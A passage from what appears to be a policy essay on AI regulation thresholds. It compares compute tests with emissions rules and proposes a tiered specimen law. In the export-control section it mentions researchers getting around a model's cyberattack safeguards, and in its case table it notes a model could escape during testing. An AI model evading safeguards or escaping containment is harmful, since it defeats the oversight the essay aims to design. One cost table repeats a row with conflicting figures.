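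Both arguments are right about some plants. A plant that emits 12 tons might pay for better equipment if cutting to 9 tons would take it out of the major class, while the plant at 3 tons has already made its cuts. A better rule would let plants leave the class but cap each one's emissions at the level it has reached. The plant at 3 tons would then have less paperwork but would still not be allowed to emit more.

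Heim and Koessler suggest letting AI developers drop precautions after a good evaluation, which could lead to the same mistake. If a model passes only because of its safeguards, dropping them is like switching off a plant's filters because its emissions are clean. An evaluation meant to end a developer's duties should test the model without those safeguards.

### An old number and a new pollutant

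In 2007, the Supreme Court held that EPA could regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. EPA concluded that once it regulated cars, factories and buildings would also need permits for those gases. The Clean Air Act required a permit to build or modify a plant that could emit at least 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons for some types of plant. Plants that could emit at least 100 tons a year also needed an operating permit. Those thresholds made sense for pollutants like sulphur dioxide, but an ordinary office building or hotel can emit more than 100 tons of carbon dioxide a year from its heating.

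U.S. Supreme Court's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014) repeats EPA's estimates of what the old numbers would have done.

| | Before | With greenhouse gases at the old thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Applications a year to build or modify | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly cost to run that programme | $12 million | Over $1.5 billion |
| Sources needing an operating permit | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
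| Yearly cost to run that programme | $62 million | $21 billion |

EPA tried to avoid this by raising the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons. Five of the nine justices ruled that it could not, because Congress had written exact numbers into the Act and an agency has no power to replace them when they "turn out not to work in practice". The Court also held that EPA should have read "any air pollutant" more narrowly, so that greenhouse gases alone would never make a plant major. Justice Breyer, who dissented on this point, would have let EPA read an unwritten exception into the number.

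But Justice Scalia said from the bench that EPA was "getting almost everything it wanted" (Leiter, 2015, *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*). Seven justices let the agency require the best available controls for greenhouse gases at any plant that needed a construction permit anyway because of its other pollutants. The government told the Court that these "anyway" sources produced about 83 percent of greenhouse gases from American plants and other stationary sources. The extra plants in EPA's phased programme accounted for only 3 percent.

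The Court's solution covered most of the largest emitters of carbon dioxide because they also emitted a lot of other pollutants. An AI law could likewise impose a new duty only on companies it already covers. That would work poorly if the danger came mainly from companies the law doesn't cover, such as a small firm with an efficient but dangerous model.

The 2014 judgment upheld the rule for "anyway" sources by relying on *Chevron*, the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The 2014 judgment still stands, but an agency that wanted to read a statute broadly today would get less help from the courts.

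In February 2026, EPA also withdrew the finding that had started the whole sequence, which held that greenhouse gases from new vehicles endanger the public. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations* notes that separate findings for stationary sources and aircraft remain in place, and Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding* adds that the withdrawal does not repeal the greenhouse gas limits in construction permits. But Trinity Consultants' *EPA Recission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding Is Final* warns that if the withdrawal survives in court, that permit programme may stop covering greenhouse gases. Bracewell (2026) reports that in June many states were still writing federal greenhouse gas standards into permits for new gas plants.

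A compute test is at risk if a legislature changes what counts toward the threshold without changing the number. Suppose it kept a threshold of 10^25 FLOP but began to count the computation a model uses to answer questions. A model with 100 billion active parameters that gave 100 million ordinary answers a day would pass the threshold in about 500 days, however little compute its training took. The judgment also strengthens the case for a statute that lets the regulator adjust the threshold, since an American agency without that power cannot assume that a court will let it update an obsolete number.

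### Heavier cars and relocated factories

A threshold that varies with context gives companies a reason to change the context. Japan's fuel economy standards, for example, set easier targets for heavier cars, and the targets drop in steps as weight rises. A manufacturer whose car is just below the next step can add a few kilograms and face an easier target.

Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found cars bunched just above the weight steps. They estimated that manufacturers had responded by adding an average of 110 kilograms to about 10 percent of vehicles. Heavier cars burn more fuel and do more damage in a crash, so this worked against the rule's purpose.

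A factory cannot easily change a region's ozone level, but its owner can build somewhere else. In *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries*, Becker and Henderson (2000) used records of American plants from 1963 to 1992 and found that when a county failed the federal air standard, the expected number of new plants in polluting industries fell by 26 to 45 percent, and polluting activity shifted towards cleaner counties. The law intends some of this shift, since new pollution does less harm where the air is clean. Even so, the fall in pollution in the regulated counties overstates the fall in the country as a whole.

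Emissions thresholds show that a use test should rely on a context that is hard to fake, such as who actually uses a product, rather than one as easy to change as a car's weight or a product's label.

### Adding up the units on one site

The European Union's Emissions Trading System requires operators of large plants to hand in an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The system generally covers a site that burns fuel if its equipment can take in fuel energy at a total rate above 20 megawatts, known as its total rated thermal input. Because this threshold measures capacity, it is closer to a compute test than a threshold in tonnes would be.

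An operator could try to stay out of the system by using several small boilers instead of one large one. Directive 2003/87/EC, which set up the system, prevents most of this by requiring that all combustion units at the same installation be added together. Five boilers of 6 megawatts each count as 30 megawatts, so the site is covered. Units under 3 megawatts do not count, which spares regulators from listing every small heater but leaves a gap, because a site with twelve boilers of 2.5 megawatts also has 30 megawatts in total and none of it counts. The gap probably matters little, since twelve small boilers usually cost more to buy and run than five larger ones.

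The system also uses measured emissions to correct its crude capacity test. Member states can exempt a site that emits less than 25,000 tonnes a year and has under 35 megawatts of capacity, if other measures achieve equivalent cuts. Since 2023, an operator that falls below 20 megawatts because it has switched to a cleaner process can choose to stay in the system for a limited time. It may want to, because many covered plants receive free allowances, and losing them would penalize the switch. If an AI law gave covered developers a benefit, such as protection from state rules, some of them might also try to stay above the threshold.

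The European Union's emissions trading system appears to have reduced emissions from the plants it covers. *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system on carbon emissions and economic performance* (Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans, 2023) compared covered plants in four countries with similar plants outside the system, some of them too small to qualify. The system cut emissions by around 10 percent between 2005 and 2012, with no sign of harm to the companies' revenue or employment.

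American law adds up sources too, but only those on one contiguous area and under common control. Companies can dispute whether sources are under common control, as at the Covington data centre. One company planned 37 diesel generators there, and another planned 33 gas generators to power the centre until it connected to the grid. The companies applied for two minor-source permits, but local groups want a single major-source permit because the generators serve one facility. In August, North Carolina approved two separate permits for a $10 billion data centre despite the same objection. Counting all equipment that mainly serves one facility, whoever owns it, would settle such cases more simply.

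The Clean Air Act also prevents plants from avoiding its threshold by spreading an increase in emissions over several years. In Serious and Severe areas, an existing major source can treat an increase as too small to matter only if its net increases over five years total no more than 25 tons. A plant that adds 6 tons a year reaches 30 tons in the fifth year, so it can't treat that year's increase as too small to matter.

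An adding-up rule must also specify what a company may subtract. Bloomberg Government's *Court Probes Accountability in EPA Air Pollution Accounting Rule* (2026) describes a rule that lets operators count future decreases when they calculate a project's emissions. A factory that adds 60 tons with a new boiler and plans to remove 45 by closing an old one could report a net increase of 15 tons. Guillén's *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy* (2026) reports that in July a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to what appears to be the same rule, but left room for lawsuits over individual cases. The subtraction is fair if the old boiler closes, so the promise to close it should be as enforceable as a cap.

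### Where the comparison with compute fails

Emissions are the harm, or very close to it, whereas compute is an input to a product that may or may not do harm. A factory that cuts its emissions from 40 tons to 24 to avoid a threshold makes the air cleaner, but a developer that trims a training run to just under 10^25 FLOP barely changes what the model can do. Staying below the threshold is therefore often a good result under an emissions rule but seldom under a compute rule.

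Training compute also does not add up across separately trained models the way emissions add up across factories. Two factories that each emit 60 tons put 120 tons into the same air, but two models trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each do not have the abilities of one trained with 1.2 × 10^25. An AI law should therefore add training runs together when one model builds on another, as the rules against splitting a run do, but not merely because one company owns both. Closing an old boiler offsets emissions from a new one, but a developer should not be able to subtract the compute of a model it retires, because withdrawing that model does not make its successor any safer.

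Emissions thresholds also stay useful for longer than compute thresholds. A ton of benzene is as poisonous now as it was in 1990, so Congress could leave the threshold unchanged for decades and it would still catch plants that release the same amount of poison. But developers can train a more capable model with 10^25 FLOP each year, so a fixed compute threshold doesn't keep tracking the same level of ability.

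## Assembling a dual trigger and testing it on cases

A law that uses a compute threshold needs other provisions to correct the threshold's mistakes. The sample rule below is tiered and includes such provisions. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations from the seven invented cases and adds a lower one for notices.

### A specimen rule

1. *Notice.* A developer must notify the regulator before it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations, or with more than 10^24 if the model learns from the outputs of one above 10^26. The developer must show its compute calculation, run a short set of safety tests after training and report serious incidents.
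2. *Evaluation.* If the total exceeds 10^26 operations, the developer must also protect the model's weights from theft and fully test the model for dangerous abilities before anyone puts it to work, including the developer's own staff.
3. *Listed uses.* A company that sells a system for hiring, medical diagnosis or hospital triage must test it for that work and correct the faults it finds. A company that uses the system must have a trained person oversee it and must tell the people it affects.
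4. *Suppliers.* A company that supplies a model for a listed use must give the system's seller the model's test results and known weaknesses, whatever its training compute.
5. *Both tests.* If a model above 10^26 operations is part of a system for a listed use, the developer and the seller must test the system together and tell each other about serious faults.
6. *Designation.* The regulator may require a full evaluation of a general-purpose model below 10^26 operations if its abilities or reach match those of models above that threshold. The regulator must apply published criteria, hear the developer first and give written reasons.
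7. *Rebuttal.* A developer may show that its model would be harmless even without safeguards. The evaluation and security duties apply until the regulator agrees.
8. *Avoidance.* The regulator may disregard an arrangement, such as splitting a training run between companies, if its main purpose is to escape a duty. Training a smaller model is not avoidance.
9. *Leaving.* A company that stops meeting a test keeps its duties for another six months.

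The suppliers' duty depends on use alone, as in Article 25 of the EU's AI Act. Joint testing costs more, so the specimen requires it only for the largest models. Joint testing is also the easiest part to drop, because the seller already gets the developer's test results and a joint test may find little more. The two companies may also have to show each other trade secrets to run it.

### Designating models below the threshold

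The designation clause follows the EU's AI Act. Under European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most capable models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

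- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach among businesses
- the number of registered end-users

The first three criteria overlap, since the usual formula calculates compute from parameters and data. The others matter more for a model that is capable or popular despite a small training run. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. But the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so reaching that number does not settle the designation.

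An earlier draft from the Council of the EU used the number of business users as a second numerical threshold alongside compute. That would have made the result easier for companies to predict, but they could have avoided the threshold by no longer registering customers just before reaching it. Designation makes this tactic less useful, but it also makes the result less certain. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal document shows the Commission gave low priority this year to further rules on the designation criteria. Developers therefore have little guidance on how the Commission would weigh, say, strong benchmark results against a small number of users.

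Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that designation can also discourage testing, because if dangerous properties trigger a law, developers have a reason not to look for them. The specimen reduces this problem by requiring every developer above the notice threshold to run a short set of tests, so none of them can avoid designation by not testing. Developers below that threshold still have a reason not to look.

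### Rebuttal, avoidance, steps and delays

Rebuttal corrects the opposite mistake, in which a harmless model exceeds the threshold. It will matter more as training runs grow. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, part of the EU's code of practice assumes that only about 5 to 15 providers will have systemic-risk duties, while estimates suggest that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. If developers requested exemptions for 80 models, and each request took one expert four weeks, the requests would take about seven years of one expert's time.

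A deadline for the regulator would protect developers from long waits, but it matters what happens if the regulator misses it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a federal framework, proposed by OpenAI in June, that would require a government centre to evaluate models before release but let developers go ahead if the centre did not finish in time. Khan points out that the requirement would then be only as strong as the centre's capacity. If a missed deadline under the specimen granted the exemption automatically, a staff shortage would have the same effect as a finding that the model was harmless. It would be better to let the developer ask a court to order a decision.

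The avoidance clause covers companies that restructure on paper without reducing the danger. American courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one in some circumstances, and Ball and Ramakrishnan cite examples from banking, labour and bankruptcy law. They expect bad-faith schemes to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. But a general avoidance rule makes the law less predictable, and an honest company may have commercial reasons for training a model in a separate subsidiary. The clause therefore depends on whether the arrangement's main purpose was avoidance, which the regulator would have to prove from planning documents.

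A developer that cuts a run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9.8 × 10^25 has not broken the avoidance clause. But it has still given notice, so the regulator knows about the model and can designate it. Under a law with only the upper threshold, the regulator would have to find such models itself.

Khan calls audits and evaluations before release a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches when it enters the frontier tier. Splitting the duties into steps makes each cost smaller, but the specimen's two steps do little to reduce avoidance. In the earlier bunching example, a single $10 million duty led developers to shrink runs planned at up to 1.37 times the threshold. If the notice costs $1 million and the evaluation $9 million, developers would still shrink runs planned at up to 1.35 times the upper threshold.

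Four equal steps of $2.5 million, at well-separated thresholds, would bring it down to 1.17 at each. If developers' plans were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, twice as many developers would shrink a run, but each would escape only a quarter of the duties, so the total value of the duties escaped would halve. However, the law would be more complicated, with four thresholds to keep current.

The delay before leaving the regulated category applies to measures that can fall, such as user numbers, and makes it less useful to lower them briefly around a reporting date. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can ask for reassessment of a designation only after six months, with "objective, detailed and new reasons", and must wait another six months if the Commission refuses. However, a developer stays regulated during those months even if it has removed the danger. Six months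 seems tolerable, but a delay of several years would take away much of the reason to make a model safer.

### The June 2026 export controls

Export controls gave the US government a much faster way to act against a particular model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work.

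Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either version, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both versions for everyone within hours. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

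The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's response and said it had damaged trust. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

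Anthropic disputed the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says that several weaker models could find the same software flaws and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. The source also said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

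The department lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, it allowed named organisations to use Mythos again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the rest on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the policy changes "recurring flip-flopping".

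Critics objected mainly to the process. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Rozenshtein calls it "standardless". Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, and said this kind of letter did not require such a review. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone. Just Security adds that it is unclear why the government singled out Anthropic's models.

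Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary government access to new models before their release. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter imposed the mandatory approval that this order had ruled out. The voluntary framework is hard to judge because the government completed it in August without publishing it. The Center for American Progress describes it as licensing that is "voluntary" in name only.

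The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but covered all foreign nationals. Export rules have treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope, and Fable's users never receive its weights when they send it a question. The policy researcher Alasdair Phillips-Robins says in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* that these laws are not "a roving license to ban unsafe products".

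A developer in the EU can at least read the designation criteria beforehand and knows when it can ask for reassessment. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk. But Article 52 does not mention a hearing before designation. The hearing rules on EUR-Lex cover a later stage, before the Commission fines a provider. The specimen therefore requires the regulator to hear the developer before designating a model.

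The government's best argument is speed, because designation would be too slow against a model that was already helping attackers. It would also be too weak, since it adds duties to a model without taking it off the market. The specimen therefore needs a separate emergency power, with written reasons, an expiry date and quick review by a court. The 45-day provisional order in the FRONTIER Act would have been long enough, since the June controls lasted 18 days. Even a lawful order can be a mistake, and Anthropic says that this one recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people, which is a reason to require evidence that the model gives attackers something they cannot get from other models.

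### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that make AI models, which would avoid much of the difficulty of identifying dangerous models. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only illustrative.

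Their case against the compute test starts with OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024. It outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. They also ask whether a law should cover a smaller model trained below the threshold if its developer used a design discovered by a covered model. A company test avoids this question because it applies to the developer regardless of which models it trains.

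Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might combine a capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology with a weaker model that has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's own processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous after it ships.

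A rule that applies to companies also removes the need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. The developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous new abilities in its models, released or not.

A company could try to escape the spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries, which the avoidance clause would address. Research spending can also be hard to measure. If a developer buys $1.5 billion of chips and uses half of them to serve customers, its research spending on chips could be counted as $1.5 billion or $750 million. A spending test therefore replaces disputes about which operations count with disputes about which dollars count, though accountants and tax authorities have experience settling disputes about spending.

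The more serious objection is that a small company may have a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules that target companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this. They still think such rules would be needed to address the distinctive risks at the largest developers. That seems right, but the law would need some other way to find the small company's model.

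The company test therefore completes the compute test and does not replace it. A compute test can bring in a model from a developer that spends $200 million a year, while a company test covers the security of a large developer's methods and staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves call a mixed design a possible "sensible, intermediate step". The specimen can include one as a tenth clause:

10. *Large developers.* A developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general AI research must also protect its training methods, guard against sabotage by its own staff, and report every six months on dangerous abilities in all its models, released or not.

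Lawfare describes another company-based design, which the US executive branch is now considering. An industry body, supervised by the government, would write binding rules for all frontier developers. This would bring in technical knowledge that the government lacks, but critics fear that the industry would control the body. The design would still need a trigger to determine which companies count as frontier developers.

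### The seven cases again

The table applies the specimen to the same seven systems as before, on the assumption that training the large model behind E took more than 10^26 operations.

| Case | What the specimen requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A. Large model used only inside its lab | Notice, evaluation and security | It could escape during the tests |
| B. Model of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, sold to millions | Notice, short tests and incident reports; full evaluation if designated | Millions may use it before the regulator decides |
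| C. Tiny triage classifier | Medical duties | A small maker may stop selling it because of the cost |
| D. Photo sorter | Nothing | Nothing the rule is meant to prevent |
| E. Small distilled model that screens applicants | Hiring duties, notice and short tests | Its developer may not know how much compute the larger model took |
| F. Large weather model | Nothing | A specialised biology model is exempt for the same reason |
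| G. Large model sold for diagnosis | Both sets of duties and joint testing | Halving its compute removes the full evaluation and joint testing |

The either-test rule missed B and unnecessarily covered F. The both-tests rule missed A, B, C and E. The specimen places some duties on A, B, C and E but none on F, because the compute test covers only general-purpose models. G's developer can still halve its training compute, but it gains much less than under the both-tests rule because the medical duties, the notice and the supplier's duties remain.

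The trigger only partly fixes the problem with B. If B gained a million users a month and designation took six months, six million people would be using it before the full evaluation began. Adding a user test above 10^25 operations, as in the rule modelled on the bank categories, would trigger the evaluation automatically and remove the wait. But it would also cover some popular models with modest abilities, and developers could avoid it by keeping their user numbers below the threshold.

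Exempting F creates a new error, because a large model trained on genetic sequences would not count as general-purpose even though it might help someone design a pathogen. A separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological data, like the one in President Biden's executive order, would cover such a model. At the rate Jack Clark gave for larger runs, that much training would cost roughly $70,000 to $100,000, so the threshold would also apply to university laboratories. Regulators could reasonably ask them for a notice and a short test, but not a full audit.

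In case A, the developer has to test the model before using it, but the Hugging Face incident happened during a test. Preventing a repeat would require another rule on how developers isolate models during tests, which would slow research. If the maker of the large model behind E keeps the model's training compute secret, the law could presume that it was above 10^26, though this would lead to some unnecessary notices.

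The lower threshold also creates work for the regulator. If all the models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 were general-purpose, the lower threshold would add about 53 notices to 24 full evaluations. That seems a reasonable amount of extra work to find out which models to consider for designation.

Even with all ten clauses, a small company could train an efficient and dangerous general model with 8 × 10^24 operations, without distilling it from a larger one, and have no obligations until the regulator learned about the model. Lowering the notice threshold to 10^24 would cover that company but also many harmless ones, so it would be worth doing only if short tests became very cheap.

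### A checklist for any proposed trigger

Many proposals list duties without the definitions or testing methods needed to carry them out. Khan notes that OpenAI's framework never defines "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term. The framework would also displace state laws. If Congress did that before the federal testing methods existed, neither the states nor the federal government would have working rules for a time. Whether key terms are defined, and whether testing methods will be ready before existing laws are displaced, are questions that apply to a bill, a regulation or a company's proposal.

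- What harm is each test meant to catch, and do the duties attached to it reduce that harm?
- Can a developer work out before training whether the rule will cover its model?
- Does each duty fall on a company that has the information and the access to carry it out?
- What is the cheapest way to escape the rule, and would taking it make anyone safer?
- What happens to a dangerous model below the threshold and a harmless one above it?
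- Who can move the threshold, can they move it both up and down, and what evidence must they publish?
- Before a regulator singles out a company, must it apply published criteria, give reasons and hear the company's side?
- How can a company leave the regime, and does leaving require a lasting reduction in risk?
- Will the tests, the staff and the money exist on the day the duties begin, and what happens if the regulator misses a deadline?
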